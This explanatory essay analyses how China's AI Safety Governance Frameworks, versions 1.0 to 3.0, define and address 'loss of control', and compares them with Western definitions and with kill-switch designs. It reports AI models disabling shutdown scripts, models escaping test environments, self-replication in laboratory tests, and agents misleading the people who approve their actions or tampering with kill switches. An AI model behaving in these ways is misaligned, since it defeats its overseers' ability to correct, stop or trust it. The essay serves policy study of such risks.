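# Loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Frameworks

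## How China makes AI rules and what "loss of control" means

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and pairs them with suggested technical or administrative remedies, called countermeasures. A national standards committee, TC260, published the first version in September 2024, revised it in September 2025 and released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The framework sorts the risks into three classes. Inherent risks are faults in the technology, such as models inventing facts. Application risks are harms from its use, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Derivative risks are wider effects on society and humanity, such as lost jobs.

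One of the entries is loss of control (失控, *shikong*), the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. Governments and researchers in Europe and the United States share this concern, and much of it is about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It is hard to say whether the Chinese framework gives misalignment more or less weight than Western policy does, because the framework has no legal force of its own and several of its key words have more than one meaning.

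### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, guides the drafting of the frameworks. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the CAC's predecessor in May 2011 to clean up the internet and manage online content. It placed the new body inside its Information Office, which doubled as the Communist Party's external propaganda office. A 2018 reorganisation moved the CAC directly under the party's Central Committee, as one office with both a party name and a state name. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of modern China at Leiden University, says in Kuo's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) that the CAC also houses the secretariat of the party's cybersecurity commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

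Laws of 2016 and 2021 widened the office's remit from content to cybersecurity, data security and privacy. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The office behind the AI risk list can therefore do serious damage to a company. It began by policing speech, and its rules still reflect that history. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, concluded that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI regulations.

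The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes technical standards under the Standardization Administration of China. It is formally in a different hierarchy from the CAC, but their leadership overlaps. A meeting agenda from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists Wang Jingtao as both deputy director of the CAC and chairman of TC260. Industry also takes part. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of the 2025 framework, alongside universities and state laboratories. The text is probably a compromise that regulators, state institutes and the firms they regulate could all accept, rather than a regulator's order.

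The third body is CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer security. UNIDIR's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)*, an entry in a United Nations policy database, dates it to 2001 and describes it as a non-governmental, non-profit centre that coordinates responses to cyber incidents and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC. CNCERT/CC organised the drafting of version 2.0. TC260 organised the work on version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice on the site of the state news agency Xinhua. The notice lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the participants, but not CNCERT/CC. The list is open-ended, so CNCERT/CC may still have contributed. The CAC guided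 both versions.

### From guidance to law

China has no single AI law. Its regulators write narrow rules for one technology at a time and base them on existing laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls this a "small-incision" approach.

Laws passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, rank highest. Below them are departmental rules (部门规章), which agencies issue and which bind companies under China's Legislation Law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has led the writing of binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. DigiChina noted that because the CAC sits under the party and outside the State Council, it is unclear whether its provisions strictly count as departmental rules. Agencies also issue opinions and notices, which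 courts cannot enforce as law.

National standards rank next. Some are mandatory, such as GB 46864 on data security. Others are recommended, and companies may ignore them. TC260 announced plans for seven recommended standards in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Notice recommending 7 national standards* (2026). Practice guides rank lower still. TC260's secretariat issues them to publicise standards and offer practical advice. One example is TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI.

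The framework stands at about this lowest level. The CAC called it a "technical document" of TC260 when announcing version 2.0, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described the first version as a toolbox rather than hard law. State television asked Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, how a text that is not mandatory can lead companies to act. Wen answered, in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies against, and that companies that follow it will gain credit with users.

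Non-binding documents have gained force in this way before. In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng, a researcher at the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, explained that the binding rules require developers to register their generative AI services and assess their safety. The assessment largely followed a February 2024 technical document from TC260 that had no legal force of its own.

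Parts of the framework have also moved from guidance towards formal standards. Four months after the first version, TC260 circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would with its nearest equivalent, the AI Risk Management Framework. But the speed of the labelling standards is weak evidence of how quickly an entry on loss of control would become a standard, because labelling generated content belongs to the CAC's oldest line of work.

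### What loss of control covers

Chinese and Western writers both conflate the central terms, so this section defines them. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Misalignment could cause this, but it could also happen if people gradually hand over decisions until nobody can take them back. Misuse means harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, such as cyberattacks or weapons. Content risk means harm from what a system generates, including output that Chinese law forbids on political grounds.

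*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two influential Western definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the sources of the risk. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. A model that ignores one shutdown command might meet the European definition, but it would meet the report's only if every other means of stopping it had also failed.

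The closest thing to a Chinese dictionary entry on loss of control is in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The entry's writer, Li Qiang, directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li reports that the Chinese literature contains no established definition of loss of control for AI. Writers usually define control and treat its absence as loss of control (失控). Li cites a dictionary and a work on command and control technology for the general meaning but describes no systematic search, so the finding that there is no established definition rests on one specialist's knowledge of the field. Still, Li was writing three months after version 2.0 of the framework appeared, and the only reference point for a definition that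 Li could take from it was a scenario in which a self-aware AI competes with people for power.

Li finds two senses in the word. It can mean that something, whether a person or a machine, fails to operate according to rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Under Li's proposed definition, which covers both senses, an AI system is out of control if it does not run according to the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise and intervene in its running. The second condition is close to the European wording, but the first is far wider because it covers any serious malfunction.

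Li records two uses that stretch the word 失控 further. A 2025 white paper on AI agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction, uses it for an agent that leaves its set course, with unpredictable physical consequences. Version 2.0 of the framework uses it for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which extremists might extract from a model. In that second use, the danger is misuse of information that escapes control, and the model may do exactly what its user asks. Counting appearances of 失控 in Chinese policy papers would therefore overstate official attention to misalignment.

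Li also borrows two tests from international law that help decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. It has "effective control" only over particular acts that it directly ordered. Neither test depends on whether anyone could stop the group, and both give odd results when applied to AI systems. A developer that builds an agent and plans its work keeps overall control even while the agent does something the developer would have forbidden. The developer lacks effective control whenever the agent acts without a specific order, as agents are designed to do.

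Western usage is no tidier, as Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deception, found when it tried to settle on a definition. For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) its staff reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments. Some of the definitions covered failures that already happen, while others applied only to highly advanced systems. The researchers gave up on definitions, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them on two scales: severity, or how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Three bands came out of this:

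- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold by which US agencies mark out a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Li asks whether the machine or human control over it has failed, while Apollo asks how bad the result is and whether anyone can undo it. Chinese debate would benefit from Apollo's scale, because one word, 失控 ("loss of control"), now covers every degree. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading journal, Zhong (钟, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, called the incident a case of 失控. Two months later Zheng (郑, 2026),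 in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, argued that isolated boundary-crossing under test conditions cannot prove that AI has fully escaped control. Zheng wanted readers to consider separately what has happened, whether it would recur in ordinary use, and what policy to choose. The two writers agree on the facts but differ over how severe a loss of control the word implies.

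### Three cases

Suppose an operator orders a model to shut down, and the model disables the shutdown script and continues its task. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mentions industry reports of this behavior. The developer did not want it, so it is misalignment. Whether it is also loss of control depends on what the operator can still do. If staff can end the process from outside, they have lost only one means of stopping the model, and the event is at most a deviation on Apollo's scale. If the model has copied itself to machines that nobody can find, they may have lost control in the full sense. A Chinese writer could use 失控 for either case.

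Suppose an attacker feeds false signals to a self-driving car's sensors and the car hits a barrier. Read literally, "behaving in ways its developers did not intend" would cover the crash. Under Apollo's distinction, though, the crash is closer to "pure malfunction" than to misalignment, because the car was still pursuing its proper goal with false information about the road. Misuse fits only loosely, because the attacker sabotaged the system instead of using it as a tool. The passenger briefly had no control, and a Chinese newspaper would naturally call this 失控. TC260 uses the word in this mechanical sense in version 3.0, for a failure that starts in one machine in a warehouse or vehicle fleet and spreads to the rest. English-speaking engineers use "loss of control" in much the same way. Barrett and colleagues build on a safety engineering method that treats accidents in general as failures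 to keep a system within safe limits, and so as losses of control.

The last case is a chatbot on sale in China that frankly answers a politically forbidden question. This is content risk, and if the developer trained the model to refuse, it is also misalignment in a narrow sense. It is not loss of control, since the company can filter the answer, retrain the model or take it offline. Whether the answer is a fault also depends on the jurisdiction, since the same answer might break no rule in France, while a refusal to shut down is a fault regardless of jurisdiction.

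### "Controllable" and "aligned"

Chinese officials often say that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable (可控, *kekong*). The phrase doesn't specify who should control AI, and policy texts give at least three answers.

One sense of control is human command over the machine, which bears directly on misalignment. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for AI to remain under human control at all times and says that resistance to shutdown calls a model's controllability and interruptibility into question.

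The second sense of "controllable" is supervision by the state. The same document proposes a "controllable" regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products while a regulator monitors them, and there the word describes risks that the authorities can keep within bounds. The word also applies to speech, as in the definition of safety guardrails that Li quotes from version 2.0, which refers to filters that keep generated content controllable and compliant. Sheehan and Singer connect the first two senses when they write that AI escaping human control would also escape the party's control.

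The third answer is independence from foreign suppliers. The stock phrase for this in Chinese industrial policy is 自主可控, "autonomous and controllable", meaning technology that no foreign government can cut off. Version 3.0 lists among its inherent risks that certain countries' export controls may interrupt supplies of chips, software and services. A factory that runs entirely on domestic chips is controllable in this sense even if its AI agents ignore instructions.

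Alignment (对齐, *duiqi*) also has two meanings. Western researchers generally use it for the effort to make a system's aims match what its developers intend. TC260 comes near to this when it warns in version 3.0 that training may fail to make a model internalise safety rules. The same document also warns that false or biased training data can disturb a model's "value alignment" and lead to illegal output. Here alignment means that the model's output conforms to approved values. Chinese testing has a similar focus. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports a comparison by CAICT, a state research institute for telecommunications and AI, which found that foreign evaluations lean towards frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A model could pass every such compliance test and still deceive its testers. A Chinese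 call for better alignment is therefore weak evidence of concern about misalignment unless the context shows that the writer means alignment in the first sense.

### Judging a risk's standing

Standing means how seriously policy takes a risk. Five questions make it possible to check:

1. Do policymakers name the risk?
2. Do they treat it as present, or as something for the future?
3. Do they attach a specific remedy to it?
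4. Does any rule oblige someone to act?
5. Does anyone check?

Naming a risk requires the least commitment of these. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and could not tell from it how the party ranks them. A risk named in guidance can also be left out of a draft standard. TC260's technical document of February 2024 advised developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and self-modification. The committee then began turning the document into a national standard, but Ng noted that the first draft, in May, did not specify those risks. The framework that TC260 published that September discussed them again at length.

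A listed risk can still be a low priority. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT classed loss of control and self-awareness as "medium-low priority" because it judged the harm unlikely in the near term, though very severe, but it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The remedies also vary in how specific they are. For loss of control, version 2.0 offers circuit breakers and one-click shutdown, which an engineer could build. For flaws that spread from open-source models into other products, Sheehan and Singer found little more than a statement that assessment should be strengthened.

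A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI, but AI Safety in China judged that it created no new binding obligations for developers and worked mainly as a policy signal. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after that year's World AI Conference, found that regulators still focused mainly on information security and content, and much less on AI systems that might move beyond human control.

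Officials from two bodies that worked on version 3.0 described the current system of checks in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said it combines companies' self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre said compliance testing still has gaps, and that China needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Neither official mentioned a test for models that deceive their evaluators or refuse to shut down.

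## The 2024 framework: loss of control as a future ethical risk

TC260 released version 1.0 in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, at the main forum of China's annual cybersecurity week. Its stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement on how countries should develop and govern AI together. The CAC issued the Initiative on 18 October 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Facing AI Employing a Safe Approach*. In its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), CAICT credits the Initiative to Xi Jinping and highlights its call to keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI.

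The principles at the front of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) include a similar list, which says AI should be "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent". This list has transparency in place of controllability. TC260 did not explain the change, and one adjective is weak evidence. However, version 1.0 has no principle about keeping AI under human control, and TC260 did not add one until 2025.

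The Chinese word 安全 in the framework's title means both safety and security. TC260 translated it as "safety", while the state news agency Xinhua used "security" in its report, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). "Security" fits most of the text better.

### The 26 entries

TC260 divided the risks into two classes, with thirteen inherent risks and thirteen application risks. The inherent risks cover models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. The application risks cover cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, which Geopolitechs mistakenly attributes to version 1.0.

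TC260's classes show where a risk arises. Sorting the same entries by the kind of harm gives a better idea of what the drafters had in mind:

| What the entries concern | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faults and weak points in models and systems | 11 | Opaque reasoning, invented facts, hidden backdoors, interrupted chip supplies |
| Data | 5 | Unlawful collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
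| Misuse | 4 | Cyberattacks, crime, weapons, "cognitive warfare" (propaganda and disinformation) |
| Content | 3 | False or illegal output, unlabelled AI content, feeds that narrow what people see |
| Social effects | 2 | Discrimination, upheaval in work and family life |
| AI escaping human control | 1 | Item 3.2.4(c) |

Several entries could go in another row. For instance, TC260 classifies illegal material in training data as a data problem, but it matters to the regulator mainly because a model may repeat it. Moving such entries would not add anything to the last row.

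The English phrase "loss of control" appears elsewhere in the list, in an entry on finance, energy, transport and medicine. There it means a malfunction caused by improper use or an outside attack, like the car in the earlier example. Anyone who searches the official English text for the phrase will find this entry but miss 3.2.4(c), which uses the word "uncontrollable".

### Item 3.2.4(c)

"Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" is the last of the ethical risks and the last of all 26 risks in the framework. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) calls it the "final flourish" of a long list that many AI experts elsewhere would recognise. The one-sentence entry says that, as AI develops quickly, it may acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans.

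Of the 26 entries, only 3.2.4(c), on loss of control, has a title that refers to the future. The entry on cyberattacks covers what people can do with AI now, and even the entry on social upheaval uses only the mild "may lead to". The sentence in 3.2.4(c) is in the present tense ("there is a risk"), so it is mainly the title that places the danger in the future.

The five things in the sentence are very different. A laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself to another server or obtain computing power without permission, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness. Seizing control is the outcome that makes the other four a concern. A tester who caught a model copying itself could not tell from this entry whether the risk had already arrived or the model would first have to become self-aware.

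The entry does not mention misalignment as a cause. It gives no reason why a system would seek power, except perhaps self-awareness, which a misaligned system does not need. If developers reward a model only for finishing tasks, it may learn to avoid interruption without having any inner life. The entry also omits resistance to shutdown and deception, although TC260's technical document of February 2024 had mentioned deception. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That is fair if biological weapons and cyberattacks count as frontier risks, but the framework gives loss of control only one sentence.

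The framework lists loss of control under "ethical risks", next to entries on discrimination and AI's effect on traditional views of employment, fertility and education. TC260 wrote that AI risks stem from technical flaws and from "misuse, abuse, and malicious use". A system that acts against its operators' wishes is much closer to a technical flaw than to misuse. Classifying it as an ethical risk groups it with other ways AI might disturb society, and also affects which remedies apply.

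### The Chinese wording

TC260 supplied the English translation, so foreign readers could reasonably treat it as authoritative. China Media Project's translation of the same sentence from the Chinese is more cautious. In that version, "it is not ruled out" that AI could do these things, which would bring a risk of AI "seeking to compete with humans for control".

The Chinese sentence that CISS quotes from version 2.0 supports this reading, because it matches China Media Project's translation of the 2024 text almost phrase by phrase. It has 不排除 ("does not rule out") where the official English has "there is a risk", and 争夺控制权 ("contend for control") where the official English has "seize control". 争夺 describes a struggle between rivals without implying who wins.

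The official English therefore makes the danger sound more probable and the machine more aggressive than the Chinese does. TC260 probably did not intend to alarm foreigners. The English sentence has grammatical errors ("become self-aware" in a series of "-ing" forms, and "seeking for external power") that suggest a hurried translation. The English text alone is poor evidence that Chinese regulators regarded an AI takeover as an established risk in 2024. In the Chinese text, they claim only that it cannot be ruled out.

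### The countermeasure

A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with one or more paragraphs of technical countermeasures and with some broader governance measures. For 17 of the 26 risks, including 3.2.4(c), it lists only one technical paragraph. The one for 3.2.4(c), paragraph 4.2.4(b), does not fit the risk. It asks for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" in AI systems that serve key sectors, such as government departments, critical information infrastructure, public safety and health.

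Paragraph 4.2.4(b) applies to AI systems in use in key sectors. A hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first, for example, should be able to cut the system off quickly and carry on without it. The paragraph does not apply to a much more capable model that a company is still training on its own servers, because that model is not yet in use anywhere. For the same reason, it would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

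Emergency controls also help only after an operator has noticed a problem, and only while the system is still within reach. The entry describes a system that copies itself and gathers resources elsewhere, so switching off the hospital's copy would not stop the others. The paragraph also does not call for checking, before release, whether a model tends to behave this way.

The mismatch arises partly because TC260 classed loss of control as an application risk. If TC260 had put it under models and algorithms, the table would probably have matched it with paragraph 4.1.1, on explaining how models reason and on secure standards for design and development. The table would also have paired it with the governance measure on explainability research. As an application risk, it shares a general set of governance measures with the twelve other risks in that class: graded management, traceable services,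 training for specialists, public education and international cooperation. The table pairs the measure on emergency response to AI incidents with the risks from backdoors, computing infrastructure and supply chains, not with loss of control.

The table was not drawn up carefully, though, so not every pairing can be taken as policy. It also lists the emergency controls in 4.2.4(b) as one of two remedies for changing views on employment and fertility. For accidents with self-driving cars and medical AI, the only technical remedy is a paragraph on tracing whether customers are using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The poor match for 3.2.4(c) may therefore reflect haste more than indifference, but it does suggest that the drafters had no remedy designed for this risk.

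The framework is more specific about weapons than about loss of control. Item 3.2.2(c) covers AI that makes it easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. TC260 asks companies to limit services to what users need, remove features that people might abuse, and improve their ability to trace the final use of their systems. A separate paragraph tells them to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets. Developers can exclude this data before training begins and continue tracing use after the product is released.

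AI Safety in China judged that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks", meaning both misuse and loss of control. That seems too harsh on weapons but right on cyberattacks, where the only technical remedy protects a model from tampering and would not stop users from asking it for malicious code. The framework probably handles weapons better because governments have controlled the trade in weapons materials for decades, so the drafters could borrow the idea of checking end use. They had no similar practice to borrow for AI systems that resist their operators.

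### Provisions that bear on control

Four other provisions come closer to the problem than the official countermeasure does, though none of them mentions 3.2.4(c).

Paragraph 5.6 calls for research on explainability, including ways to correct errors in AI decision-making. Its purpose is to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems", the nearest the text comes to describing misalignment. It responds to the first risk the framework lists, which is that the workings of deep learning are so opaque that people may be unable to predict a model's output or correct it quickly. Being unable to correct a system is part of losing control of it. China Media Project wrote that eliminating the "black box" was not possible given how developers build large language models. The paragraph sets no condition that a model must meet before release.

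Paragraph 6.1(d) asks developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep "value and ethical risks" controllable. Alignment here most likely means conformity to approved values, because the rest of the paragraph is about bias and the quality of training data. A generous reading would cover loss of control, which TC260 classifies as an ethical risk. The paragraph would then apply to loss of control during training, unlike 4.2.4(b).

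In paragraph 5.1, TC260 proposes that China register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, as well as systems in particular industries, and require them to have safety protections from design and testing through to maintenance. This is the only place in version 1.0 where a system's capability would trigger a duty, regardless of who uses it. TC260 did not give a figure for the threshold, and the proposal could take effect only through a later binding rule.

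The motive for the proposal may have had little to do with loss of control. *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, contrasts the proposal with the existing approach, under which all AI systems need assessment and approval. On the firm's reading, only systems above the threshold or in the chosen industries would need approval in future. That would remove a burden from everyone else without necessarily adding one for the most capable models. The firm's reading goes slightly beyond the framework's text, which mentions registration rather than approval.

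The plainest statement about human control is in paragraph 6.3(h), under which users in key sectors should supervise what AI does and ensure that it operates "under human authorization" and remains "subject to human control". Under 6.3(i), they should also avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, record each time staff overrule it, and be ready to return to human or traditional methods after an accident. These are sound precautions against a gradual loss of control, but the duty falls on users such as ministries and power companies, which can rarely see how a supplier trained its model.

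### What a risk list shows about priorities

Version 1.0 shows that by September 2024 a Chinese standards committee working with the CAC was willing to publish the idea that AI might compete with humans for control. How much this risk concerned the committee is much less clear. DLA Piper notes that the framework sorts risks by type, not severity, whereas the European Union's AI Act assigns AI systems to four levels of risk.

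Loss of control comes last in the framework's list of risks, but its position is an ambiguous sign of how much priority TC260 gave it. The list moves roughly from the inside of a model to the systems around it and then to society, so both the most distant and the gravest dangers would be expected at the end. The number of entries on a subject is not a much better measure of priority, because TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and divided familiar subjects, such as data handling and software flaws, more finely than unfamiliar ones.

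Officials' actions around the same time are better evidence of their priorities. The framework called for rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the CAC published draft rules five days later. The office must have been working on them already, so the framework's list reflected an existing priority. Even a binding rule can overstate official interest. According to China Media Project, the CAC had required watermarks on AI-generated video since 2022, but some large companies removed them for paying subscribers and the authorities seemed to ignore it.

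According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, TC260's February 2024 document, the one on its way to becoming a national standard, focused on content that violates "core socialist values", discriminatory content and commercial violations. In an interview with Xinhua four weeks before the framework came out, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen spoke of preventing fake information, leaks of personal information and breaches of intellectual property. The newsletter's summary of the interview does not mention loss of control.

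## The 2025 revision: preventing loss of control as a principle

TC260 gave loss of control a more prominent place in version 2.0, which it released on 15 September 2025 in Kunming, again at the main forum of cybersecurity week. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the preface as describing progress in AI as "beyond expectation". The drafters pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to small, capable models that anyone can download and run.

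On the day of the release, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) paraphrased an official from CNCERT/CC, which organised the drafting, as speaking of a "safe, trustworthy and controllable" AI ecosystem. TC260 had left "controllable" out of its list of adjectives in 2024, so the word had returned, at least in the announcement.

The basic structure stayed the same. These are the changes that bear on loss of control:

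| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | None on human control | Trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |
| Scenario | AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and contends for control | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence |
| Class of risk | Application risk | Derivative risk |
| Remedy | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control |
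| Grading | A proposal to grade AI systems | Three factors and five levels of risk |

### The fifth principle

Version 2.0 added a fifth governance principle to the four in version 1.0. TC260 kept it in version 3.0, where the official English heading is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). It is the only one of the five headings in that version that names a particular danger. The other four describe ways of governing, such as being prudent, agile and open to cooperation.

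失控 can also mean an ordinary malfunction, so the heading leaves some doubt about which danger the drafters meant. Two Chinese summaries suggest they meant the more serious one. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes the aim as avoiding "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development". Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, similarly wrote of runaway risks that could threaten human survival, and of keeping AI firmly under human control, in a commentary that Jiang reports.

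The 2024 remedy covered only AI already in use in key sectors. As a principle, preventing loss of control applies, at least on paper, to everything in the framework, including the training of new models. But the principle doesn't assign tasks to anyone, so its practical value depends on the accompanying scenario, remedies and grading scheme.

### A sudden leap

The scenario changed little from 2024, but the drafters added that AI might begin to contend for control after "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", in the English wording Jiang quotes.

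The addition matters for testing. If a dangerous ability grew gradually, testers could expect to see a weak version of it in one model before a strong version appeared in a later one. A sudden leap would remove that warning, and good results for last year's model would be weak evidence that this year's is safe. The natural response would be to test every new model during training and again before release. But the word "leap" also ties the danger to a dramatic future event, so a developer can reply that it has not happened yet.

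Self-copying may not require a leap. AI Safety in China describes a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of several Chinese papers released between June and September 2025. The researchers put agents into realistic situations in which a misaligned model might decide to replicate, either because the load on the system spiked or because the agent was losing its operating resources. They tracked whether each model recognised that something needed doing, formed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and checked that the copy had served its purpose. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The result shows that testers could study part of the scenario on existing models, without waiting for self-awareness. It does not show that models in ordinary use are copying themselves, because the researchers designed the situations to bring the behaviour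 out.

The 2025 framework also moved loss of control from application risks to the new class of derivative risks. That class also includes the falling value of labour, heavy use of electricity, land and water, and users' emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. The move makes some sense, because humanity losing control would be a social catastrophe. But most of the other entries describe the effects of widespread AI use, whereas a model could escape from its developer's servers before it had any customers. In 2024 TC260 had classed the risk as an ethical problem rather than a technical flaw, and the new class doesn't treat it as a technical flaw either.

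The drafters explained the weapons risk much more fully than loss of control. They said that developers train models on broad datasets, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look up further material. Extremists could use both to design and make weapons. The remedy that Sheehan and Singer quote, keeping sensitive data out of training, addresses the first step of that sequence. The drafters gave no such sequence for loss of control. A leap in intelligence might explain how a system could compete with people for power, but not why it would do so.

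### Human control in the appendix

A new appendix sets out basic principles for trustworthy AI, and human control comes first. Sheehan and Singer quote its requirement for a human control system at "critical stages", so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". According to Jiang, the appendix also covers value alignment.

Human control comes first in the appendix, but preventing loss of control comes last among the governance principles in version 3.0, so the order is weak evidence of priority. The content of the requirement is more informative. It goes beyond the 2024 advice to users in key sectors, because "critical stages of AI systems" could include design and training as well as use.

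"Final decision-making authority" is harder to apply to agents. An agent may carry out several hundred small steps to complete a task, and its operator cannot approve each one, so somebody has to choose in advance which steps are critical. The operator must also know what the agent is really doing. If an engineer signs off a maintenance plan but the agent has left out the plan's true effects, the engineer has formally made the final decision without having control. The requirement therefore works well for systems that act without seeking approval, but much less well when a system gives misleading information to the person approving its actions.

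### Circuit breakers and one-click control

Sheehan and Singer quote a proposal to address loss of control with "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control", which operators could use in "extreme situations". Geopolitechs calls both kill switches, though they work differently.

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current automatically when it exceeds a set limit. For an AI agent, engineers would probably put the breaker between the model and its tools. Every command, whether to run code, move money or open a valve, would pass through a gateway that inspects it and stops forwarding commands once the agent crosses a limit. The engineers would have to choose a measurable signal, such as spending, failed logins or commands per minute, set the limit, and decide who may reset the breaker. The breaker acts in milliseconds with nobody on duty, but it responds only to the signals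 it measures.

One-click control needs a person to notice trouble and press the button. The system also needs an up-to-date list of every running copy of the agent, a way to cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, and a command that ends its processes on all machines at once. If the agent runs physical equipment, the equipment must end up in a safe state. "Control" is also broader than "shutdown" and could mean human operators taking over while the software keeps running.

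Either device would deal well with an ordinary fault, such as an agent that repeats the same order a thousand times.

An agent that resists being stopped can disable a kill switch that runs as a script on a computer it can edit, but a switch in the infrastructure that starts and stops the machines works without the agent's cooperation. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's regulator IMDA, recommends, for the agent OpenClaw, running kill switches on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda drawn up by scientists from several countries, treats this advice, China's circuit breakers, and the stop button in the European Union's AI Act as a common baseline for human control.

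Version 2.0 recommended circuit breakers but did not require them, whereas European law requires a stop button for high-risk systems. The *Singapore Consensus* states that version 2.0 "mandates" circuit breakers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly lists it as non-binding guidance.

One-click control has the same weakness against self-copying as the 2024 emergency controls. A breaker could help if engineers had designed it to stop self-copying, for example by blocking large outgoing transfers or the rental of new servers. It would have to act before the copy was complete, because afterwards the operator would have to look for the copy on other people's computers.

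Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, creates the same difficulty. The developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so a central switch would be useless even if no model had escaped. Each user would need a separate switch, and a criminal would not install one. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. Its drafters warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

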